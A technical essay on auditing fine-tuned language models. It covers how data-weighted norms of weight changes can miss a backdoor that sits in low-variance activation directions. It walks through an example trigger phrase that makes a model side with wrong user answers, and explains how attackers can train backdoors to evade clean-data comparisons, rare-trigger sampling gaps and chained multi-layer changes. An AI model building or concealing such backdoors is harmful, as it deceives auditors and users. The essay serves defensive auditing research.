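# Weight changes hidden in low-variance activation directions

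## What a data-weighted norm measures and why it can miss a large change

Fine-tuning trains an existing neural network further on new data, which changes the numbers in its weight matrices. A data-weighted norm is a single number that measures how much such a change typically alters a layer's output on ordinary data. Engineers who compress or merge models use this measure routinely, usually under another name. It is also a natural first measurement for an auditor checking whether a fine-tuned model hides something. However, it can miss a weight change that is large and matters a great deal on a few inputs, because such a change can barely affect the average.

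The auditor here has a base model, a fine-tuned copy of it and a sample of ordinary text. The auditor is worried about a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes an auditor in nearly the same position, who has both sets of weights but no access to the fine-tuning data and no idea what to look for. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) builds a small backdoor by fine-tuning a language model to answer simple factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and trains the model to agree with the user instead. A successful backdoor of this kind makes the model follow the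 wrong suggestion nearly every time the phrase appears. Accuracy on normal questions stays at about 88%, so the model looks ordinary to someone who never guesses the phrase.

### One layer and one weight change

Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, each of which multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W. Each token of text (a word or piece of a word) produces one x at each layer, so a page produces hundreds per layer. The weight change, ΔW, is the fine-tuned model's matrix minus the base model's, and it changes the layer's output on a given input by ΔW x. This calculation holds x fixed at its value in the base model. In the fine-tuned model, the earlier layers have changed too, so x is slightly different, and a score for one layer doesn't include that difference.

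How big is ΔW x on average? The squared length of any vector v equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix v vᵀ, so

‖ΔW x‖² = tr(ΔW x xᵀ ΔWᵀ).

Now average over ordinary inputs. ΔW is the same for all of them, so the averaging touches only the x xᵀ in the middle:

E‖ΔW x‖² = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ), where Σ = E[x xᵀ].

Σ is the input covariance without the mean subtracted, so a component shared by every input counts in full. This matrix is not strictly a covariance, but *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation* (Hameed, Tam and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word for brevity and notes that the usage is loose. The data-weighted norm, the square root of the trace, is the root-mean-square change in the layer's output.

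The formula becomes much easier to read in terms of the eigenvectors of Σ. These are perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length one, and the eigenvalue λᵢ that belongs to uᵢ is the mean squared component of ordinary inputs along it. Writing Σ as the sum of the terms λᵢ uᵢ uᵢᵀ and substituting gives

E‖ΔW x‖² = λ₁‖ΔW u₁‖² + λ₂‖ΔW u₂‖² + …

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) derives the same sum and calls it the perturbation energy. Each term multiplies how strongly the weight change acts on a direction by how much activations on ordinary data vary along that direction (λᵢ). A low-variance direction has a small λᵢ, so its term can be close to zero even when the weight change acts strongly on it.

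Two other norms need no data. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. Because the eigenvectors are perpendicular and of length one, its square also equals ‖ΔW u₁‖² + ‖ΔW u₂‖² + …, which is the sum above with every eigenvalue replaced by 1. The Frobenius and data-weighted norms therefore rank all weight changes alike only if every eigenvalue is the same. Otherwise the data-weighted norm can fall anywhere between √λ_min and √λ_max times the Frobenius norm, depending on which directions the change acts on. The spectral norm is the largest output change that ΔW can produce on any input of length one, including inputs in directions that actual prompts may never reach.

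### Why compression and merging use the average

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, and pruning sets some weights to zero. Both replace W with an approximation meant to keep the layer's outputs nearly the same. In *CubicQuant*, Gao (2026) explains that without data one minimises the squared Frobenius norm of the weight error, but with representative inputs one can minimise the expected output error, which is given by the same trace formula. *KronQ* (2026) describes squared output error on a set of sample inputs as the standard layer-by-layer objective, and *Any-Rate* (2026) also uses it. Both papers build on GPTQ, a quantization method from 2022.

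Pruning offers a fair test of whether the weighting earns its keep. Gupte and colleagues removed half the weights of the model Gemma-2-2B in three ways. Magnitude pruning drops the smallest weights, which minimises the Frobenius norm. Wanda also takes account of the mean square of each input coordinate, so it uses the diagonal of Σ, and SparseGPT approximately minimises the full data-weighted norm. They then checked whether sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into interpretable features, still worked after being trained on the unpruned model. On two tests of whether switching features off had the intended effect, magnitude pruning cut the scores by up to 60% and 80% in the worst layers, while the other two methods stayed within 15–25% of the original. So the data matter a lot. (The finer approximation bought little: Wanda, with only the diagonal, did as well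 as SparseGPT or better on most measures.)

Model merging, which combines several fine-tunes of one base into a single model, leads to the same formula. Hameed and colleagues start from the RegMean objective, which picks the merged matrix whose outputs are closest, in mean square, to those of each fine-tuned model on that model's own data. Each term of this objective is a squared data-weighted norm. Du and Lin (2026), in *Dynamic Model Merging Made Slim*, have no task data to weight by, so they minimise plain Frobenius error.

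Average error is the right target for these jobs because a compressed model handles many ordinary requests, nobody has arranged the rounding errors to do harm, and extra precision in directions that inputs hardly use is wasted. Even so, *Leech Lattice Vector Quantization for Efficient LLM Compression* (2026) calls this measure a very coarse approximation to the effect on the model's loss (its training error), because it treats layers as independent and ignores what later layers do with the error. Gupte and colleagues saw this problem in their model, where the middle layers had the lowest perturbation energy but suffered the most damage, apparently because errors from earlier layers had accumulated. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) partly corrects the measure by giving more weight to tokens where the loss is sensitive to the layer's output.

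None of these fixes helps much with a backdoor, because they still average over ordinary data. Someone other than the auditor may have chosen the input that triggers the backdoor.

### Changes A and B

Suppose a layer has three input directions, u₁, u₂ and u₃, with eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0.000001, so ordinary inputs have root-mean-square components of 2, 1 and 0.001 along them. Change A maps u₁ to an output of length 0.1 and the other two directions to zero. Change B maps u₃ to an output of length 2 and the other two directions to zero.

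For A, the mean squared output change is 4 × 0.1² = 0.04, so the data-weighted norm is 0.2. For B, the mean squared output change is 0.000001 × 2² = 0.000004, so the norm is 0.002.

| | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 0.1 | 2 |
| Spectral norm | 0.1 | 2 |
| Data-weighted norm | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Output change on the input 3u₃ | 0 | 6 |

The first two rows agree because each change acts on a single direction. B is twenty times as large as A in the Frobenius norm but a hundred times smaller in the data-weighted norm, so an auditor who ranks the two by their effect on ordinary text will examine A and accept B without examining it.

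Suppose an input has a component of 3 along u₃. Change B then moves the output by 2 × 3 = 6, which is 3,000 times B's score and 30 times A's. The component is unusual only in its direction, since ordinary inputs to this layer have a root-mean-square length of about 2.24 (the square root of the sum of the eigenvalues).

Such an input can exist even when the eigenvalue is a millionth. Suppose a fraction p of inputs have a component of 3 along u₃ and the rest have zero. The mean squared component is then 9p, and setting 9p equal to 0.000001 gives p ≈ 0.00000011, or about one input in nine million. B's score is still 0.000004, the mean square of an output change of 6 on one input in nine million. The score is accurate, but it averages millions of zeros with one large value, so it doesn't show how large the change is on the rare input.

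A layer receives one input per token, so if documents are 1,000 tokens long and the trigger affects a single token, one input in nine million corresponds to about one document in nine thousand. An attacker would probably choose a much rarer trigger. If ordinary inputs also vary slightly along u₃, they account for part of the tiny variance, so inputs like this one must be even rarer. Probability bounds make this trade-off precise.

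A fine-tune may well contain both changes, which makes B even harder for an auditor to detect. The squared scores add because A and B act on different eigenvectors, so the total is 0.040004. Its square root is 0.20001, compared with 0.2 for A alone. B would need a size of 200, instead of 2, to contribute as much as A. A fine-tune that contains B can therefore have a normal score, and comparing total scores across fine-tunes will not reveal B.

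### How much room real layers leave

The example's ratio of four million to one between the largest and smallest eigenvalues is plausible for a real layer. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the eigenvalues in a transformer's feed-forward layers as a power law, with the k-th largest proportional to k to the power −α. Across 10,000 directions, an exponent of about 1.65 produces that ratio. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) plots the eigenvalues for one layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Only a few dozen of the layer's thousands of directions are above the cut-off that a popular editing method uses to separate occupied directions from free ones. By that standard, most directions in the input space have low variance, and a change like B could be hidden in many of them. A dormant neuron, whose output stays at or near zero on clean inputs, adds another low-variance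 direction to the next layer's input.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) provides evidence that weight changes in low-variance directions can alter a model's behaviour a lot. Its method is designed to rewrite individual facts in a model without disturbing the rest. It estimates the input covariance from 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia, keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.01, and projects every weight change onto their span, an approximate null space. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the new fact to the old one on 98.9% of the edited prompts, up from about 8%.

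They do have side effects, though. In the same experiment, the score for leaving related facts alone fell from 89 to 68. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) attributes part of the problem to the covariance matrix typically having no eigenvalue of exactly zero, so every edit slightly changes the outputs it should preserve, and these changes add up. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the main results and found that performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but deteriorated after about 5,000. When Yang and colleagues switched the projection off and kept the rest of the method, editing success hardly changed, which makes sense if the projection removes only a few dozen directions out of thousands. AlphaEdit is therefore good evidence that useful changes fit into low-variance directions, but much weaker evidence that keeping them there protects everything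 else.

Fine-tuning can put a change in low-variance directions even if no one deliberately projects it onto them. Hameed and colleagues show that gradient descent builds ΔW by adding up products of an error signal and a layer input, so the directions on which ΔW acts come from the fine-tuning data. If that data contains a trigger, the trigger's direction is among them. The auditor computes Σ from ordinary text, in which that direction may hardly appear. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds that in a simplified setting a poisoned model is most sensitive to triggers along the directions where the data vary least.

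An attacker can also deliberately make a change harder to detect on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained versions of their backdoored models with a penalty for departing from the base model on clean inputs. Two methods that compare the models' activations or output probabilities on ordinary text had worked well on the original backdoors. When the penalty was added, both methods ranked the words that would reveal the backdoor much lower. Neither method is a data-weighted norm, and the experiment does not establish which input directions the altered backdoors used. But a data-weighted norm also relies on a change having a measurable effect on ordinary text, and the penalty trains the model to reduce that effect.

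## Estimating the input covariance and splitting the weight change by direction

In the example with changes A and B, the eigenvectors and eigenvalues were known. An auditor has to estimate them from a sample of text, and ordinary mistakes in doing so can make a change like B look even smaller. With careful estimates, the auditor can make a table that shows, for each range of input variance, how much of the weight change lies there and how much that part adds to the score. B is easy to see in such a table, even though it is too small to notice in the total score.

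### Recording a layer's inputs

Each weight matrix needs the covariance of the vectors it multiplies. In most language models, the query, key and value matrices of an attention layer multiply the same vector, so one covariance serves all three. The down-projection, the output matrix of a feed-forward layer, needs its own. *NerVE* (2026), a study of feed-forward layers, records the down-projection's inputs with a pre-forward hook, a function that runs just before the layer does. The study processes one layer at a time and discards each covariance after extracting the eigenvalues, which reduces memory use.

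The auditor can estimate the covariance without storing the inputs by keeping a running sum of x xᵀ and dividing it by the number of inputs at the end. Double precision is safer for this sum, because single precision carries only about seven significant digits, which puts an eigenvalue four million times smaller than the largest close to rounding error. Clearly negative eigenvalues indicate an error, because a covariance matrix can't have any.

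A likely mistake is to record the wrong vector, for example the residual stream (the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to) before normalisation rather than after. You can catch this by multiplying the recorded inputs by the base model's W, adding any bias, and comparing the result with the layer's actual output. A second check, which reveals a transposed matrix or a wrong scale, is to average ‖ΔW x‖² directly over a few thousand inputs and compare it with the trace formula on the same inputs.

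Running the base model matches the definition of the score, which holds x at its base value. Using fine-tuned activations instead may make little difference for the leading directions. Ruscio and Thompson (*The Geometry of Learning*, 2026) used a ratio to measure how strongly the weight changes from ordinary post-training concentrate in the top 50 input directions. For the query and key matrices of two models, switching from base to fine-tuned activations changed the ratio by less than 0.07 from about 1.8. They didn't test low-variance directions this way, so a careful auditor would compute the results with both sets of activations.

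### Choosing the calibration set

The calibration set determines which directions count as low-variance. Ruscio and Thompson measured how much of the same query and key weight changes in a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B fell in the top 50 directions. The share was 3.36 times the random share when they estimated the directions from Wikipedia text, and 4.21 times when they used assistant conversations.

Compression results depend on the calibration sample too. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) reports that calibrating on general web text instead of Wikipedia text raised a compressed Llama 3 8B's classification accuracy from 43.69% to 45.19%, but made the model worse on Wikipedia text. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026), calibrating on a web crawl made coding ability collapse when pruning removed 60% of the weights, although earlier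 work had found the same crawl competitive at moderate sparsity. *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (2025) concludes that a calibration set's quality fundamentally depends on the pattern of activations it produces.

The clearest example of a covariance estimated from unrepresentative inputs comes from looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times, feeding its output back in. *Quantizing Looped Transformers* (Li, 2026) studied a quantizer that minimises the data-weighted norm of the rounding error, using a covariance estimated only from the first pass through the loop. In the model Huginn-3.5B, the 32 leading directions of the looped state at the first pass barely overlapped with those at the last (a mean squared cosine of about 0.6%). The quantizer could therefore move error into directions that had little variance in the first pass but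 that later passes used. On five of nine models it did worse than plain rounding, which uses no data. Collecting inputs from every pass beat both methods on all nine.

Li calls this calibration blindness. The optimiser put error where the sample penalised it little, without anyone intending to hide it. Going from 50 prompts to 1,000 didn't help, because the extra inputs came from the same pass. An auditor should therefore prioritise variety over size, and include code, several languages, chat formatting, tool output and text that the model itself generates. *Preserving Mathematical Reasoning in Compressed Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory-Aware Low-Rank Approximation* (2026) compares the uncentred covariance from clean web text with the covariance from states that occur during generation, which is one way to look for a gap. A simpler check is to leave one source out of the calibration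 set and compute the score on that source; if the score jumps, the set is too narrow.

### Centring and very large activations

A textbook covariance first subtracts the mean input, μ. If C is this centred version, then Σ = C + μμᵀ and

tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ) = tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) + ‖ΔW μ‖².

Centring drops the last term, which is the effect of the weight change on the mean input. Suppose the inputs' components along u₁ in the example average 1.9. Their mean square is still 4, but 3.61 of it comes from the mean and only 0.39 is variance. The centred score for change A is √(0.39 × 0.1²), or about 0.06, instead of 0.2, even though A's effect on the outputs hasn't changed.

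Centring can also remove a direction from the leading group. *HeadEdit* (2026), a method for adjusting model behaviour, finds the main directions in the differences between paired examples. After centring, the top eight directions captured only 43.0% of the squared length of the mean difference in a Llama model, compared with 79.6% in a Gemma model. The uncentred version is the right default here because its trace formula gives the actual mean squared output change. Library routines for principal component analysis usually centre by default, which is easy to detect because the uncentred eigenvalues should add up to the mean of ‖x‖².

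A few tokens can also dominate the total variance. Many language models produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates, often at the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction held 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied. Their sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. The fraction missed outside that direction was about 890 times the fraction missed overall. When the error along the dominant direction is negligible, this ratio is roughly 1/(1 − w₁), where w₁ is that direction's share of the variance.

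The same arithmetic applies when an auditor divides the squared score by the mean squared length of the inputs. If one direction accounts for 99.9% of that mean squared length and ΔW does not act on it, the result is a thousand times smaller than it would be if the auditor divided by the mean squared length in the remaining directions. If ΔW does act on the dominant direction, that direction can contribute nearly all of the score.

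How much a few directions dominate the input variance depends on the matrix. Delisle and Tan measured the residual stream before normalisation. Normalisation rescales each token's vector, which reduces the influence of tokens with very large vectors. At the normalised attention inputs of OLMo-2-1B, Ruscio and Thompson found that the top 50 directions held only 30–42% of the total variance. Down-projections usually have no normalisation just before them. Li studied the first layer of Ouro-1.4B, a looped model, and found that on the first pass through the loop, the largest of the 5,632 eigenvalues of the down-projection's input covariance was at least 1,000 times any other.

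Giving any dominant direction its own row in the table solves the problem. Leaving out the first token sometimes works too. It cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

### How many tokens the estimate needs

A sum of n terms of the form x xᵀ has rank at most n, so with fewer tokens than input dimensions, some estimated eigenvalues are exactly zero regardless of the layer. Any weight change along the corresponding eigenvectors scores zero.

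Some fact-editing methods need to invert the covariance. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculated the minimum number of tokens this takes in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*. It is about 6,400 for GPT-2 XL and 16,384 for GPT-J. Editing was worse with only the minimum, and in Llama-2-7B the matrix sometimes couldn't be inverted, apparently because the inputs were too alike. They recommend ten times the minimum, or about 110,000 tokens for Llama-2-7B. The older editing method MEMIT used 44 million.

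An auditor should treat ten tokens per dimension as a minimum, because that figure comes from a test of whether edits worked, not of whether the small eigenvalues were accurate. If the inputs are independent and Gaussian and every true eigenvalue equals 1, random-matrix theory predicts that the estimates will range from about 0.47 to 1.73 with ten tokens per dimension, and from 0 to 4 with one. Tokens from the same document resemble each other, so real samples give less accurate estimates than independent samples of the same size.

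Li's counts for one layer of Huginn, which has 10,560 input dimensions, show what happens in practice.

| Cut-off, as a fraction of the largest eigenvalue | Eigenvalues above it, 50 prompts | Eigenvalues above it, 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/1,000 | 43 | 20 |
| 1/10,000 | 2,120 | 3,047 |
| 1/100,000 | 2,919 | 7,462 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 2,919 | 9,621 |

The 50 prompts contain 2,919 tokens, so the covariance estimated from them has only 2,919 nonzero eigenvalues. An auditor with only that sample would find 7,641 directions that appear to have no variance. With 1,000 prompts, all but 939 eigenvalues are above a millionth of the largest.

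The leading directions need far less data. *GlowQ* (2026), a quantization paper, found them stable with as few as 32 calibration samples and attributes this partly to the large gaps between the top eigenvalues. Their stability is still worth checking. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) analyses the covariance of gradients instead of inputs, and found that the top 128 directions from 200 text samples were not stable between two halves of the sample.

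A more useful check for low-variance directions is to compute the eigenvectors from one half of the documents and measure the mean square of the other half's inputs along each of them. If this held-out value is several times the eigenvalue, the eigenvalue mostly reflects sampling error, and the auditor should use the held-out value instead.

### Splitting the change into bands

The auditor sorts the eigenvectors by eigenvalue and groups them into bands, each covering, for example, a factor of ten in eigenvalue. Bands are better than single directions because a new sample mixes eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues, while the space they span together changes much less.

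For each band, add up ‖ΔW uᵢ‖² over its eigenvectors and divide by the squared Frobenius norm, ‖ΔW‖². This gives the band's share of the weight change. Then add up λᵢ‖ΔW uᵢ‖² over the same eigenvectors and divide by tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ), which gives its share of the squared data-weighted norm. For a fine-tune that contains both A and B, the result is:

| Direction | Eigenvalue | Share of ‖ΔW‖² | Share of squared data-weighted norm |
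|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 4 | 0.25% | 99.99% |
| u₂ | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| u₃ | 0.000001 | 99.75% | 0.01% |

A low-variance band will nearly always have a big gap between the last two columns, so the gap isn't suspicious in itself. Comparing a band's share of ‖ΔW‖² with its share of the directions is more informative, because the two would be equal on average for a randomly oriented change. Here u₃ is one of three directions and has almost all of the change.

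Ruscio and Thompson measured something close to this split by dividing each eigenvector's share of ‖ΔW‖² by its share of the input variance. In six fine-tuned models, measured at one layer, the top 50 directions held 43–61% of the variance, but this ratio averaged 0.053 to 0.156. The leading directions thus received a much smaller share of the change than of the variance. Across 14 comparisons, the query and key changes still put about twice the random share into the top 50, but in a layer with 4,096 dimensions that is only 2.4% of ‖ΔW‖². An auditor can therefore expect nearly all of an ordinary weight change to lie outside the leading directions, and will need finer bands than "top 50" and "the rest".

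### Where to put the threshold

Some methods need a single cut-off and treat the directions below it as the approximate null space. AlphaEdit used 0.01, and Liu and colleagues give 0.02 as a typical value. Such a number means little without knowing how the matrix was scaled, because summing over 100,000 inputs instead of averaging makes every eigenvalue 100,000 times as large.

A relative cut-off, such as a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue, removes that problem but lets one direction with very large variance determine the cut-off. In the Ouro-1.4B layer, the first pass supplied 99.5% of the total over four passes. Li's combined covariance had only one eigenvalue above the relative cut-off, although each later pass alone had between 974 and 1,194. A cut-off relative to the median eigenvalue should be more robust, provided there are many more tokens than dimensions.

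Wherever the cut-off is set, inputs still have some component along the directions below it, so AlphaEdit's edits slightly change outputs that they should preserve. Liu and colleagues call this knowledge leakage. They collect the inputs whose outputs should stay fixed as the columns of a matrix K₀, and measure leakage as the Frobenius norm of ΔW K₀. Because K₀K₀ᵀ is the number of inputs times Σ, leakage equals the data-weighted norm multiplied by the square root of that number.

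Small leaks can add up quickly. If a thousand edits each had B's score of 0.002, the total would be about 0.06 if their effects were unrelated and 2 if they all pushed the outputs the same way. On Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's leakage grew over 2,000 successive edits and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which doesn't project at all. After 5,000 edits to facts in a standard test set, none of AlphaEdit's edits still worked. BetaEdit adds a penalty on leakage and also protects earlier edits, and 89.0% of its edits worked. Without the penalty, BetaEdit's success fell to zero, and its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 59.0 to 10.0. (Removing the extra protection for earlier edits was just as damaging, so leakage isn't the whole explanation.)

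Even a single weight change confined to directions with eigenvalues below 0.02 can have a sizeable effect on ordinary text. If its Frobenius norm is 10, its data-weighted norm can reach √0.02 × 10 ≈ 1.4, seven times that of change A.

Low-variance directions can also be important to a model's predictions. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found that 2 of the 768 dimensions in the residual stream of GPT-2, a small language model, held 90% of the variance after block 3. Salfati kept only the highest-variance dimensions in blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The intact model's perplexity was 47. It rose to 3,441 with 8 dimensions, which held about 95% of the variance, and was still 145 with 256 dimensions, which held about 99.9%.

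This is less strange than the 99.9% figure suggests, because two dimensions hold 90% of the variance, so the missing 0.1% is about 1% of the rest. The damage also accumulates over several blocks. Even so, the model clearly relied on directions that a variance cut-off would discard. When Salfati added small amounts of noise along one direction at a time, the model's predictions were about equally sensitive to all 768 directions. A small eigenvalue means that ordinary text rarely moves the activations in that direction, but the model could still be sensitive to such a movement.

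### Inputs that the sample misses

No choice of cut-off can make up for an input that is absent from the sample. In the example, one input in nine million has a component of 3 along u₃ and the others have none. A calibration set of a million inputs contains at least one such input with probability

1 − (1 − 1/9,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 10%.

In the other 90% of samples, the estimated eigenvalue and B's estimated score are both zero. If exactly one of these inputs appears, the estimate is 9/1,000,000 = 0.000009, which is nine times too high. The estimate is correct on average, but it is wrong in every sample and usually too low.

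An auditor needs to sample about 27 million inputs for a 95% chance of catching at least one such input. That is feasible, since MEMIT used more. But the attacker chooses how rare the trigger is, and a trigger ten times rarer requires a sample ten times larger. An invented phrase like Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" may not occur in any text the auditor can collect.

This affects the band table less than it affects the score. B's entry in the ‖ΔW‖² column depends on ‖ΔW u₃‖², which is 4 whether the estimated eigenvalue is zero or 0.000009, so the lowest band still contains 99.75% of the change.

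### Adding a constant to every eigenvalue

Engineers often add a small multiple of the identity matrix, εI, to an estimated covariance. They do it mainly to make the matrix safe to invert, and *GlowQ* notes that shrinking the estimate in this general way also reduces small-sample noise. In an audit it has another effect, because

tr(ΔW (Σ + εI) ΔWᵀ) = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ) + ε‖ΔW‖².

The squared score becomes 0.04 + 0.01ε for A and 0.000004 + 4ε for B. The two are equal when ε = 0.039996/3.99 ≈ 0.01, and B ranks higher for any larger ε.

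| ε | Regularised score of A | Regularised score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 | 0.200 | 0.063 |
| 0.01 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.632 |

Adding ε = 0.01 treats inputs as if they had an extra root-mean-square component of 0.1 in every direction. This is a hundred times the actual root-mean-square component along u₃, so almost all of B's new score comes from the auditor's choice of ε. Reporting the ranking over a range of ε, along with the value at which it flips, is more honest than presenting the result for one value as a measurement.

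Default damping settings from compression software aren't a safe guide. Li used 1% damping for most of Huginn's layers and 10% for one. GPTQ's usual code takes these percentages of the average eigenvalue. In the three-direction example, 1% of the average is about 0.017, which is enough to rank B above A. In a real layer with thousands of directions that have almost no variance, the average can be tiny compared with the largest eigenvalues, and the same 1% might change nothing.

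Adding εI also assigns the same variance to every unseen direction. Li points out that damping stabilizes the calculation but can't supply the covariance of directions that the calibration data missed. A large weight change in those directions will raise the score, but the auditor still doesn't know which of them a real prompt could activate.

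## What a small data-weighted norm guarantees

Suppose the auditor has estimated the covariance accurately and change B's score is 0.002. One inequality then limits how often B can have a large effect on inputs like those in the calibration set. A second limits B's effect on any single input, but this limit rises with the input's Mahalanobis length, so B can still have a very large effect on a sufficiently unusual input.

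### How often a large change can occur

Write s for the data-weighted norm, so that s² is the mean of ‖ΔW x‖² over ordinary inputs. For any positive t,

P(‖ΔW x‖ ≥ t) ≤ s²/t².

This is Markov's inequality. Let p be the share of inputs on which the output changes by at least t. Those inputs contribute at least p t² to the mean squared change s², and the other inputs can't contribute a negative amount, so p t² ≤ s².

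For B, s² is 0.000004.

| Output change of at least | Largest possible share of ordinary inputs |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 25 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 1 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 9 million |
| 60 | 1 in 900 million |

A bound of one in nine million still allows about 110 events in a billion inputs, and a widely used model processes a billion tokens quickly. No proof can tighten this bound, because the rare inputs in the original example reach it exactly.

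The same calculation for change A allows a change of 6 on one input in 900, so A's guarantee is ten thousand times weaker than B's. But A changes the output by that much only when the input's component along u₁ reaches 60, 30 times its usual size.

The bound also applies to all ordinary inputs together, not to triggered inputs separately, so a backdoor with a 100% attack success rate satisfies it if the trigger is rare enough.

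### How large the change on one input can be

Let Σ^½ be the matrix with the same eigenvectors as Σ and the square roots of its eigenvalues. If no eigenvalue is zero, Σ^½ has an inverse, Σ^−½, and

‖ΔW x‖ = ‖(ΔW Σ^½)(Σ^−½ x)‖ ≤ ‖ΔW Σ^½‖₂ × √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x).

Here ‖·‖₂ is the spectral norm, and the inequality follows from its definition. The last factor is the Mahalanobis length, which measures each component of x relative to its usual size. An auditor can replace the first factor with the score s, because s is the Frobenius norm of ΔW Σ^½ and the spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm.

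For B, the first factor is 0.002. The input 3u₃ has a Mahalanobis length of 3/0.001 = 3,000, so the bound is 6, which equals the change B produces. No input with a Mahalanobis length below 3,000 can make B change the output by 6.

*A simple proof for the multivariate Chebyshev inequality* (Navarro, 2013) shows that the mean squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean equals the number of dimensions, whatever the distribution. The uncentred length used here has the same property, so its root-mean-square value is about 1.7 in the example and 64 in a layer with 4,096 input dimensions, both far below 3,000. Markov's inequality, applied to the squared length, implies that at most one input in 3 million has a length of 3,000 or more in the example, and at most about one in 2,200 in the larger layer. Both bounds are weaker than one in nine million because they count inputs that are unusual in any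 direction, including directions on which B has no effect.

Assuming that the inputs are Gaussian would give much stronger limits. In Navarro's two-dimensional example, at least 75% of any distribution has a squared distance below 8, but for a Gaussian the figure is 98.2%. For B, the assumption would imply that a component 3,000 times its usual size never occurs. A trigger is exactly the kind of input that breaks this assumption, so the auditor can't rely on it. (A monitor could flag inputs with a large Mahalanobis length as they arrive, if real triggers turn out to have one.)

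Navarro's version of the bound leaves out any direction whose eigenvalue is exactly zero. A weight change along such a direction scores zero, but it can have an effect of any size on an input with a component along that direction. A low score therefore limits how often large effects occur on data like the calibration set, but not their size.

### Where the bounds stop

The Markov bound applies only to the distribution that produced Σ. If users send the rare inputs a thousand times as often as the calibration source does, the limit for B rises from one in nine million to one in nine thousand. The bound offers no protection against an attacker who types the trigger into every prompt. The Mahalanobis bound still holds because it applies to any input, but the attacker chooses the input and therefore its Mahalanobis length.

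Estimating Σ from a sample also weakens the guarantee. Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, warn that plugging poor estimates into such bounds can give unreliable results. They describe a corrected bound on the probability that the next observation of a single quantity falls far from the sample mean. With N independent observations, this bound never goes below 1/(N + 1), however extreme the threshold, because the next observation is as likely as any of the other N to be the most extreme. Without further assumptions, a sample of a million inputs therefore can't support a bound of one in nine million. Even nine million tokens may not be enough, because they aren't independent.

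Stellato and colleagues also prove a version for vectors. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the probability of a Mahalanobis distance of 3,000 or more is at most about one in 2,200 if the mean and covariance are known. If they are estimated from a million independent inputs, the bound is about one in 220. Testing outputs directly has a similar weakness. Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* that, under certain conditions, a planted change can with high probability leave results on a fixed secret validation set unchanged.

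Changes in earlier layers are a separate problem. If they move the input from x to x + δ, the layer's output changes by

(W + ΔW)(x + δ) − W x = W δ + ΔW(x + δ).

The score measures only ΔW x. It leaves out W δ, the change caused by changes in earlier layers, and ΔW δ, which arises because the new weights act on a shifted input.

Inherited error can make up most of the total. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights and activations of small language models to four bits and split the squared change in activations into inherited error, new error and their interaction. Inherited error dominated in nearly all cases in their 760-million-parameter models. The accumulated error correlated strongly with the accuracy of the rounded models, while two common measures of extreme activations did not predict it. The same split applies to a fine-tune, but the proportions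 may differ because rounding disturbs every layer on every input.

An attacker could build a backdoor that exploits this. Suppose B's output change of 6 becomes a component of 6 along a low-variance direction of the next layer's input, and a second weight change acts on that direction with strength 2. The second layer's output then moves by 12. If ordinary inputs have a root-mean-square component of 0.001 along that direction, each change scores only 0.002. In the base model, the trigger might produce no component along the second direction, so a Mahalanobis length computed from base activations could look ordinary.

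If every layer's input is held at its base value, the Markov bounds simply add. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with seven large matrices each, for a total of 224. If all 224 changes had B's score, the probability that at least one of them moved its output by 6 would be at most 224 in nine million, or about one in 40,000 per token.

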